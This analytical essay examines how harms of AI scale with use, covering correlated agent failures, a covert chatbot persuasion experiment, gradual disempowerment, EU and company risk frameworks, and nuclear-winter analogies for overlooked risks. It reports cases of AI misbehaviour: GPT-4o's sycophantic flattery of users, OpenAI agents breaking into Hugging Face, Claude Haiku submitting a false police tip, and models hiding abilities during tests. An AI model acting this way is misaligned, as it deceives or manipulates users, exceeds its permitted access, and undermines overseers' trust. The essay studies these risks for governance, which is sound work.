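Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 10 whether or not the agents have anything in common. What changes is how far the number strays from 10. If N is the number of agents, p the chance that one fails and ρ the correlation between any two, then

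standard deviation = √[N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)]

The standard deviation of the number of failures is √9.9, or about 3, if failures are uncorrelated, so the company will almost always see between 0 and 20 failures. It rises to √(9.9 × 100.9), or about 32, if the correlation is 0.1.

When the standard deviation is larger than the average, most days are quiet and a few are very bad. For example, suppose that an unusual input reaches all the agents on about one day in 11, that each agent then has an 11% chance of failing, and that none fail on other days. The average is still 10 failures and the correlation is still 0.1, but about 109 agents fail together on a bad day. If the agents failed independently, a day with 100 failures would practically never occur.

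More agents do not smooth this out:

| Agents | Expected failures | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99 | About 31,000 |

Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about finance, where banks normally rely on gains in one place to offset losses in another. If every bank's agents use the same AI model, part of the risk remains no matter how many agents there are. They also argue that monitoring can't substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. That conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that a reviewer cannot stop the harmful action in time, so it depends on whether that assumption is true. All their numbers are illustrative.

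Nobody has measured the correlation between failures of AI agents at work. The closest evidence is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compares the answers of several hundred language models to multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In another set, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

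Language models from the same company agreed with each other more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A bank that buys from two leading suppliers to avoid shared errors may therefore get less protection than it expects.

These percentages are not values of ρ, and they probably exaggerate the shared faults. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on them more often than chance. And if the answer key is wrong, accurate language models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. But even a small correlation can matter. At 0.01, the standard deviation for 1,000 agents is still about 10, three times the figure for independent agents.

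Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably poor matches whom competent human recruiters would also have rejected. The rest lost the second chance that a recruiter with different judgement would have given them, and no firm could have seen this in its own results.

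Ordinary software has already failed on many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Most of the machines were working again within about a week because technicians could remove the faulty file. Recovery would be harder if faulty AI agents had made payments or changed records before anyone stopped them, because someone would have to find and reverse each action.

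### A feared effect that turned out small

A widely used chatbot could change the result of an election by slightly influencing many voters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested for a version of this effect in 3,160 people.

The participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The researchers expected persuasion to be easier on this subject because it is not prominent and appeals to people in different parties.

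The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point. At the end of the experiment, some people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted real influence would have to persuade people openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to anger its customers.

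AI can be very persuasive, despite the covert campaign's small effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. The advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that must avoid suspicion can't use this advantage, which may be why the covert campaign had so little effect.

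There is also little sign of mass persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if such a powerful tool worked in the real world, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This is some evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because a one-point shift is hard to separate from everything else that moves an election.

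A one-point shift can still matter, since among 50 million voters it would amount to 500,000, enough to decide a close race. But somebody would have to push all of them the same way, on a subject where they are as easy to persuade as on basic income, without rival chatbots or campaigns pushing back. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect keeps growing. Over a year, it would reach 6 or 7 points if it grew steadily, but stay near 1 if it levelled off. A year-long experiment could show which happens.

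### Science with more papers and fewer topics

Institutions can adapt to a technology in ways that none of their members intends. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, examined 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI tools had more successful careers, but science as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of topics. Work that used AI moved towards areas with plenty of data and led to less follow-up research.

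An evaluation of an AI tool would measure only the benefit to its user. The narrowing of research topics appears only when someone compares what thousands of scientists chose to study. That narrowing has been measured, but its cause is less certain. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and fields with plenty of data may attract both AI and researchers for other reasons. The papers also span several generations of AI, so they provide little evidence about the agents that now do research largely by themselves.

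A second change is in how scientific ideas are checked, though people have argued for this effect rather than measured it. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind expects a wave of AI-generated ideas and calls validating them the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. It adds that peer review will need help to keep functioning.

Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test them all. With AI, it thinks of 20 and tests 12. Judging by an evaluation of the AI model's ideas, the laboratory's productivity would seem to have doubled, but it tests only 20% more hypotheses than before. After a year, it has 96 untested hypotheses.

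Twelve tested results are better than ten, and the 96 untested ideas are not harmful in themselves. They would cause harm if scientists could not tell which ideas deserved a test, or if overloaded reviewers began to approve work they had not properly checked. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that choosing problems, gathering physical evidence and validating results will limit science once reasoning is abundant. Mathematics is a partial exception, because computers can check proofs as well as find them.

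*Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026) argues that AI could flood government agencies with more submissions than they can handle, even if each submission is harmless. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, warn of rebound effects, in which efficiency gains from AI lead people to use more of a resource, but they do not estimate how large these effects are.

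### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control of its future through many small decisions to replace people with AI, even if no AI system seizes power.

The argument starts from why economies, governments and cultures serve people. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. A government that mistreats its population risks strikes, lost revenue and an army that will not obey.

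If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most of the work institutions now rely on people to do, competition will push firms and governments to use it. Institutions will then need people less and have less reason to look after them. Losses of economic and political influence can also reinforce each other. People with less economic power have less influence over the law, and a government that depends less on them may then do less to protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively permanent loss of human influence and possibly extinction.

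This could happen even if every AI model passed every test and did what its owner asked, because the harm would come from what the owners want and from the competition between them. That makes it a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, as well as an effect of scale.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent for governments needing their people less. Many of them depend little on taxes and are not very responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that needing people less is dangerous mainly where their rights were already weak, though even Norway still needs its people to run the country.

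AI models that reliably serve their users would help people notice dangers, but might not prevent the problem. People could ask them which policies threatened their interests, and then vote and organise accordingly. This would help less against a danger that people see and cannot stop. For example, a firm might learn from its AI adviser that everyone will be worse off if all firms replace their staff, but that it will go bankrupt if it alone refuses. Governments solve some problems of this kind with laws and treaties, so the outcome depends on whether they act while voters still have leverage.

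Another objection is that people can be secure without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they keep their property and their votes. But they live among younger people who love them, run the institutions that pay their pensions, and expect to grow old themselves. It is unclear how much of that protection would survive if AI ran the institutions.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out three steps that an argument for permanent disempowerment has to establish: AI must take over important decisions, people must lose meaningful influence as a result, and every realistic way of regaining it must disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone is not enough, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI, the ability to replace it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to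 expect pressure towards the first two steps. Their case for the third is the weakest and most speculative, since societies have sometimes recovered rights that they had lost for decades.

### Which effects have evidence, and which could be catastrophic

The table ranks the effects by how good the evidence is, whether it points to a large harm or a small one.

| Effect | Kind of evidence | Path to catastrophe |
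|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Measured in a randomised experiment, and small | Weak |
| Higher prices from interacting software | Measured at petrol stations, simulated for language models | None apparent |
| Narrower science and slower checking | Narrowing measured, but with an uncertain cause; slower checking only argued | Indirect |
| Correlated failure | Shared errors measured in tests, failures at work only calculated | Credible if agents run essential services |
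| Failures spreading through large groups of agents | Mostly theory and scenarios | Credible under the same condition |
| Gradual disempowerment | Argued | Credible, but the case for permanence is weak |

The order is nearly the reverse of what a worried official would want, partly because researchers can run experiments on opinions and prices but not on the collapse of a payment system or the decline of democracy. The lack of data on the last three effects is therefore weak evidence that they are small.

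High prices are unlikely to cause a catastrophe because regulators can see them and firms can turn off the software. Narrower science could contribute to one indirectly, for example if researchers neglected a danger they had little data on.

Correlated failure has the clearest path to catastrophe. Many AI agents would have to control something vital, such as payments or electricity, those agents would have to encounter the same trigger, and people would have to be unable to take over before the damage became irreversible. The first two conditions become more likely as organisations hand more work to a few AI models. The third depends on whether organisations keep staff and equipment that can do the work without AI, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

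Gradual disempowerment would be worse, since it might leave nobody able to repair the damage, but it requires a longer chain of events over a longer time. That gives people more chances to intervene, provided they recognise the change while they can still reverse it.

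## What AI risk assessments cover, and whether the nuclear winter comparison holds

Whether anyone notices a slow or collective effect of AI in time depends partly on what companies and regulators have agreed to look for. The most detailed public list is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety section, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to developers of the most advanced AI models. The experts who led the drafting assumed this meant 5 to 15 companies.

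### The EU's four named risks

A company that signs the Code must assess four risks for each of these AI models:

- Weapons: the AI model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident of that kind.
- Cyber offence: it could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the AI model.
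- Harmful manipulation: someone could use it to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Testers can judge much of this by examining a single AI model, for example by checking whether it gives a novice useful advice on growing a pathogen. Of the four, manipulation of large populations comes closest to being an effect of scale.

The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to cover serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread widely. Signatories must therefore also draw up their own list of risks. The Code gives examples to consider, including economic security, public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power. Signatories should take into account how many people use the AI model, how it interacts with other AI systems, whether it tends to collude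 with them, and whether a failure could set off a chain reaction.

But a risk counts as systemic under the Act only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced AI models. The petrol-pricing software of 2017 was far less advanced than that, and cheap language models also keep prices high in simulated markets. A company could therefore reasonably conclude that higher prices are not specific to its newest AI model and leave them off its list. Hacker and colleagues object that discrimination and false information can also do widespread damage, whether or not the model behind them is advanced. They add that finance researchers have looked for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, while the Act ties it to the capabilities of a single product.

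They think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, does better. It places duties on any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nobody has shown that harms begin at 45 million users, but the number of users is at least the right kind of thing to measure when looking for effects of scale.

The Code's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable also favour tests of single AI models. For the four named risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. They may add other measures, but a tier based on capability alone stays the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Companies can also skip outside evaluation if, among other conditions, a model scores no higher than one they have already accepted as safe. A cheaper model that scored slightly lower than its predecessor but attracted ten times as many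 users would meet that condition. Another condition concerns new ways for harm to occur, but the growth in use would count only if the developer recognised it as one.

After release, signatories must monitor the AI model's effects. The European Commission's examples include user feedback, incident reports, rewards for finding faults, and watching social media. These methods work when somebody notices that something has gone wrong, but a driver who pays three cents more for a litre of petrol has no reason to report it. The Commission also lists support for independent research on an AI model's effects, and such research is more likely to find this kind of harm.

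In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 AI models on the Code's four named risks, using 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. They sometimes reworded a harmful request or placed it in a simulated workplace conversation. When they counted only each model's worst answer to an item, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Results from testing a single AI model therefore depend on wording, even for the harms the tests are designed to find. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may cover other harms poorly or not at all. Of the 21 people they asked to try their website, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

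### What the companies track

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. Because the frameworks and rules share an origin, the similarity between the risks they list is weak evidence that the lists are complete. The nuclear winter studies that all started from 5 Tg of soot share a starting point in much the same way.

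Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". That definition is broad enough to include almost any effect discussed here, but the policy's four thresholds are narrower. They cover AI that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, help experts develop new ones, sabotage the organisations relying on it, or automate research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. Anthropic deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

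Two of these thresholds depend on more than the ability of one AI model. The threshold for sabotage applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have access to sensitive assets, so a model could cross it because people came to depend on it more. For automated research, Anthropic watches the pace of progress and would consider the threshold crossed if AI capabilities advanced as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two, and if automation was plausibly a major cause. Testing a single AI model could not replace this measurement of a whole system over time.

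OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with EU and California law. It covers the EU's four named risks, but OpenAI has defined no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". The company believes that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand.

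The same document gives an example of severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". An effect that cost a billion people two dollars each would cause $2 billion in losses without any incident. The example shows the kind of event OpenAI had in mind, though it does not set the limits of the company's definition.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "critical capability levels", at which an AI model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

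The effects of scale from the previous section fit into these documents as follows:

| Effect | EU Code | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | One of the four named risks | Google DeepMind has a capability level for it; OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring; Anthropic has no threshold |
| Higher prices from interacting software | Collusion counts as a source of risk, but the harm is not specific to advanced AI models | No category |
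| Correlated failure | Companies should consider the number of users | No category |
| Failures spreading between agents | Companies should consider interactions and chain reactions | No category |
| Narrower science | Not mentioned | No category |
| Gradual disempowerment | Concentration of power and harm to democracy are examples to consider | No category |

Loss of control concerns AI that people cannot direct or shut down. It does not include gradual disempowerment, in which every AI system may still obey its owner. A correlated failure could also happen among agents that anyone could switch off, if nobody realised in time that they had all made the same mistake.

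### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

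OpenAI had run its usual checks before releasing the AI model. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have delayed a release. It released the model because the trial users had been pleased, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI thought part of the cause was a change in training that rewarded the AI model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the new reward probably weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. The later trial with users measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up button, so a trial with a hundred times as many people would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

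A tester could have noticed the flattery in a single conversation, so it was a fault that a better test of one unit would have found, not an effect of scale. The harm it could do depended on how many people used ChatGPT and what they used it for, since flattery matters more in personal advice than in fixing spreadsheets. OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

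OpenAI also corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday 27 April something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the AI model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The case shows that testers can measure the wrong thing and that a company can repair some mistakes within a week.

### The argument from nuclear winter

Someone who has read the history of nuclear winter might suspect that AI assessments leave out something worse than flattery. The argument goes like this:

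1. For decades, assessments of nuclear war left out an effect that may be the largest of all.
2. The causes were general. People tested single weapons, measured what was easy to measure, and had an interest in the answer.
3. AI assessments have the same weaknesses.
4. Therefore AI assessments probably leave out something serious.

An obvious weakness is that nobody knows how large the omitted effect was. If Los Alamos is right that 100 small bombs would send only 0.2 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere, an assessment that ignored smoke would have been badly done but roughly correct about that war's effect on the climate. The highest famine estimates for a larger war also depend on a guess that countries would stop trading food.

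Omitting nuclear winter was a mistake even if the effect turns out to be small. The National Academy's panel could not have known that in 1975, and a competent assessor should not ignore something that has a fair chance of being the worst consequence of a war. But the argument relies on past cases to predict how often assessors miss effects that turn out to be serious, so the true size of this one matters. Someone who thinks nuclear winter has an even chance of being severe should count it as about half a case.

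The Antarctic ozone hole, which the official estimates also missed, is firmer evidence because scientists measured it. In the debate on supersonic aircraft, by contrast, chemists raised the alarm before anyone had built a large fleet. These cases are not a random sample of technologies, so they show that serious omissions happen but not how often.

### Were the causes general?

Assessors' interests are the weakest explanation for why nobody had calculated nuclear winter before 1982. The Pentagon had interests at stake, but the Academy's panel, which had no weapons to build or targets to choose, also compared a war's smoke and dust to a volcanic eruption. Political interests better explain how governments responded to nuclear winter after 1982. Having independent bodies assess AI risks might therefore make the assessments more honest but not more complete.

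Testing weapons one at a time is also only part of the explanation, because planners had records of the fires in Hamburg and Hiroshima but did not use them to estimate smoke.

Nobody could reliably calculate a mass fire until the 1980s, which explains why there was no good estimate before then. But Crutzen and Birks needed little more than multiplication for their rough estimate, so the missing science does not explain why nobody had made one earlier.

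Luck explains why the discovery came in 1982 and not some other year, since Crutzen happened to have measured smoke in Brazil shortly before he agreed to write about nuclear war. The sceptic could also raise this as an objection. But if the discovery depended on the right person turning to the problem by chance, the official assessments had no dependable way of making it. If the chance of this were 5% in any year, the average wait would be 20 years, and about one time in seven it would be more than 37. This supports the argument, because a process that finds its largest omission by accident after a couple of decades is a poor model to follow.

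The remaining explanation is close to Eden's. Organizations measured what helped them answer their own questions, and nobody had the job of asking what else a war would do. The same could happen with other technologies.

### Do AI assessments share it?

In some respects they do. OpenAI, for instance, tracks a risk only if the company can measure it. Measurable thresholds are useful because a company cannot quietly reinterpret them when a release is due, but a danger nobody knows how to measure stays off the main list, however large. OpenAI also keeps a second list for dangers it understands less well, such as AI that hides its abilities during tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The examples on that list are still capabilities of a single AI model.

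After finishing the EU Code in 2025, the leaders of its drafting group wrote that the Commission's AI Office had excellent staff but few of them, and that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the office. They wanted a special unit for this. Their complaint would also have applied to the Pentagon of the 1960s.

The parallel is weaker for research outside government. Nuclear planning was secret, and few outsiders could study it, whereas many people study AI and some have already considered effects of scale. Hacker and colleagues have published a list of risks that the AI Act leaves out, Kulveit and colleagues have described gradual disempowerment in detail, and *Position* warns that AI could reduce public debate to artificial agreement even if each answer it gives is harmless.

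However, two reports in the 1960s had also identified smoke as a danger. They did not estimate how large the danger was, so officials could do little about it. Most of the effects in the table above are now at about that stage.

### The case for learning from use

The most important difference between the two technologies is that people can observe what AI models do as companies release them one after another, but nobody can fight a small nuclear war to test its effect on the climate.

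OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment, but did not always favour it. In 2019 it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it was worried about misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it explained that it had once expected very powerful AI to arrive in a single jump, so it made sense to practise by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now expected a continuous series of systems, and thought it could make the next one safe by learning from the current one. Laboratory tests can't show all the ways people will use or abuse a product. If the company kept its AI models private until it was sure of them, it would have to guess at these uses for longer, and society would then face a much larger change all at once.

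GPT-4o supports the argument because internal tests missed a problem that ordinary users found within days. Running the same tests for another six months would not have found it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rely less on what companies learn. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting those products adopted across an economy. Invention can be fast, but adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations change, which often takes decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rebuild them around the new machines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and insurers want evidence.

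On this view, the capability of the newest AI model is a poor guide to how soon it will change society, and people will usually have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making institutions resilient to unforeseen harms rather than trying to predict each one. They do not dismiss effects of scale, and they think that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as inequality, loss of trust and democratic decline deserve more attention than the sudden catastrophes that company frameworks concentrate on. They would probably agree that AI assessments leave out something serious, but deny that it has to be found before release.

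### Delay, thresholds and dependence

People can learn from use only if the harm shows up soon enough. Suppose that harm is proportional to use but appears after a delay. While people wait for the harm from today's use, use keeps growing. The harm already on its way, as a multiple of the harm that is visible, is then

2^(delay ÷ time in which use doubles)

| Delay between use and harm | Use doubles every 6 months | Use doubles every 2 years |
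|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 2 months | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 16 | 2 |
| 5 years | About 1,000 | 5.7 |

When the delay is only a week, the first signs of trouble accurately show its full extent. But if the delay is two years and use is growing fast, a problem that looks small when people discover it will grow to 16 times that size, even if they freeze use at its current level that day. The table also shows that much depends on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, because if use grows slowly, a two-year delay only doubles the damage.

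Margins at the petrol stations began to rise about a year after competing stations had adopted the pricing software, and most of the stations that adopted it did so within a single summer. Software that fits into an existing routine can spread much faster than electric motors, which required a new factory. Even slow adoption does not guarantee that harm will be noticed early. CFCs spread openly for four decades before anyone realised that they might damage the ozone layer, because nobody was measuring the right thing.

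A gradual release gives no warning of a threshold unless people measure something that changes before the threshold is reached, as damping does on a footbridge. The release may also be less gradual than it looks, since AI use has grown over years but OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of users in two days. If an update contains a fault that makes many agents fail together, the number of agents updated at once matters more than how long they have been in service. The EU Code lists staged access, widened as monitoring results come in, as one example of a safety measure, but signatories can choose others.

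How much people depend on a technology affects whether they can act on what they learn about its harms. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because it still existed and nobody had reorganised their work around the flattering version, which had been out for five days. Withdrawing an established AI model is harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. A firm that hands its accounts to AI agents may find it harder still to go back. If a fifth of the staff who could do the work by hand leave each year, about a third of them will be left after five years.

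### Two months to find a false tip

Learning from use also depends on someone monitoring that use. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

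The tip did little damage, since it had ended up marked as spam, and it was the act of a single AI model. It is relevant because the conditions for noticing it were unusually good. The model belonged to Anthropic, which was testing it or using it internally, and the false tip was a distinct event with a date and a recipient. A slow rise in prices or a gradual loss of people who can check a bank's accounts has none of these advantages. The tip still took two months to surface, so a diffuse effect could well take years.

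Anthropic did find the problem, publish it, and suspend live internet access for its internal evaluations. In the table above, a two-month delay adds only about a quarter to the eventual harm, even when use doubles every six months. The delay is alarming mainly because harms that are harder to see would take at least as long to find.

Learning from use also stops when companies stop releasing their newest AI models. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause protects the public from undiscovered faults, which is a good reason for it. But if a company keeps using an unreleased model internally, only its own staff can see what happens, and outsiders lose the evidence that iterative deployment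 depends on.

The objection from gradual release is therefore strong for harms that appear quickly, grow in proportion to use and can be undone. Watching for these harms and correcting them may work better than any test beforehand. The objection is much weaker for harms that appear years later, start abruptly or are hard to reverse. Correlated failure and gradual disempowerment each have at least one of these features.

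### From an omission to a serious one

Reading company frameworks is enough to show that they leave out correlated failure. The comparison with nuclear winter adds evidence only about effects that nobody has thought of yet, and it cannot show that such effects are probable.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the widespread use of AI will have a serious effect that nobody has imagined, a 70% chance that assessments before release miss it, and a 40% chance that people then notice it too late to reverse it. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 14%. To get above 50%, each figure would have to be about 80%, and nothing in the nuclear record justifies figures that high. But a 14% chance of something serious and irreversible would still be a large risk.

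These figures also depend on what people do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, criticises treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the danger depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. Similarly, people are less likely to miss an effect if they look for it.

### Nuclear winter or nuclear war?

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack used the comparison differently in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024. They were responding to a one-sentence statement from May 2023 in which hundreds of leading figures in AI ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack revives an early Cold War idea, leaves out what people later learned about nuclear weapons, and encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that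 drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. They propose thinking of AI as a disruption of global systems, closer to the uncertain and complex cascading effects of a nuclear winter. They believe the disruption has already begun, with disinformation that causes distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation and synthetic media that weaken democracy.

They are right that a technology's immediate effects may not be its worst, and that a danger can be very serious without ending everything at once. An official who thinks only about a sudden AI takeover could miss most of the effects in the table.

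But their version plays down the fact that a nuclear winter begins with a nuclear war. The war is sudden, somebody has to start it, and preventing it also prevents the winter. The acute danger and the slow one are two stages of the same disaster. The same could be true of AI if a cyberattack or a faulty update stopped thousands of agents that ran payments or electricity, and the damage then spread. The EU's four named risks are mostly possible triggers of this kind, so companies' work on them is not a distraction from systemic harm.

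The harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack give as examples have no single trigger. They build up from daily use, as lead pollution from petrol did, and people could reduce them gradually. Some may also be small, as the covert chatbot campaign described earlier suggests.

Their examples also lack the feature of nuclear winter that matters most for risk assessment, which is that the danger was overlooked. Disinformation was among the most widely discussed dangers of AI in 2024, whereas no one calculated the smoke from burning cities for 37 years.

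## Research practices that could find such effects before deployment

Chance played a large part in the discovery of nuclear winter, but some research methods rely less on it. A harm can depend on scale in five ways: rare events add up, a threshold is crossed, units affect one another, surroundings adapt, or effects accumulate slowly. Each method suits only some of these. The American research programme on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s shows that a government can pay to look for such harms before a technology is widely used.

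### Running rival simulations on identical inputs

In a model intercomparison, several groups run their own simulations with the same inputs to find where and why their results differ. Climate scientists began doing this because early climate models disagreed substantially, and they have since organised more than 30 such projects. The National Academies want US agencies to support a series of these comparisons on nuclear war, covering every step from the choice of targets to the effect on food supplies.

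The groups working on each step would report their lowest and highest results. The organisers would use that range to choose fixed inputs for the next step. For example, every climate group might simulate 1, 5 and 20 Tg of soot. Any disagreement about temperature would come from the climate models, since all of them started with the same amount of soot. If the fire groups later settled on 2 Tg, readers could estimate the cooling from the results for 1 and 5 Tg.

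Researchers have already done something like this for one step, though not as a planned joint project. Harrison (2026) reports that four climate models given 5 Tg of soot in the lower stratosphere all produced more than a decade of global cooling. Most of the dispute must therefore concern earlier steps. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) likewise traces the opposite conclusions of Mills's group and Los Alamos to the fuel each assumed and to how each put soot into its climate model.

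The Los Alamos group listed its critics' objections in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*: too little fuel, too much wind, no heat from condensing moisture, and too short a simulation. An intercomparison could test all four. With two settings for each, such as low and high fuel, testing every combination would take 16 runs. Changing one setting at a time would take only five but could mislead. Suppose a fire with little fuel in dry air sends up 0.1 Tg of soot. Adding moisture alone changes nothing and adding fuel alone raises the figure to 0.3 Tg, but adding both raises it to 4 Tg. Someone who made one change at a time would conclude that moisture doesn't matter. The Livermore results in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* make such an interaction plausible, because soot from the low-fuel fire stayed low even though that simulation included moisture.

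Even careful simulations are hard to compare without a shared plan. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung and colleagues (2025) put 12 to 24 Tg of soot into a Canadian climate model. The simulated world cooled for years, but land warmed in the first northern summer after a winter war, and warmed most with the least soot. Robock, who reviewed the paper, objected that the team called for intercomparison but hadn't used the soot amounts that Toon's group studied in 2019. He also asked why the soot disappeared so much faster than in earlier work. Another reviewer noted that three of the four cases had only three runs each, which may be too few to separate a real response from natural variation. Using the same amount, height and type of soot as an earlier study, and more runs, would have helped show whether the summer warming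 came from the Canadian model, the soot inputs or chance.

Climate scientists already run shared experiments on a similar problem. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) reports one on adding particles to the stratosphere to limit global warming to 1.5°C. Benjamin Wagman, who led Livermore's nuclear winter study, took part.

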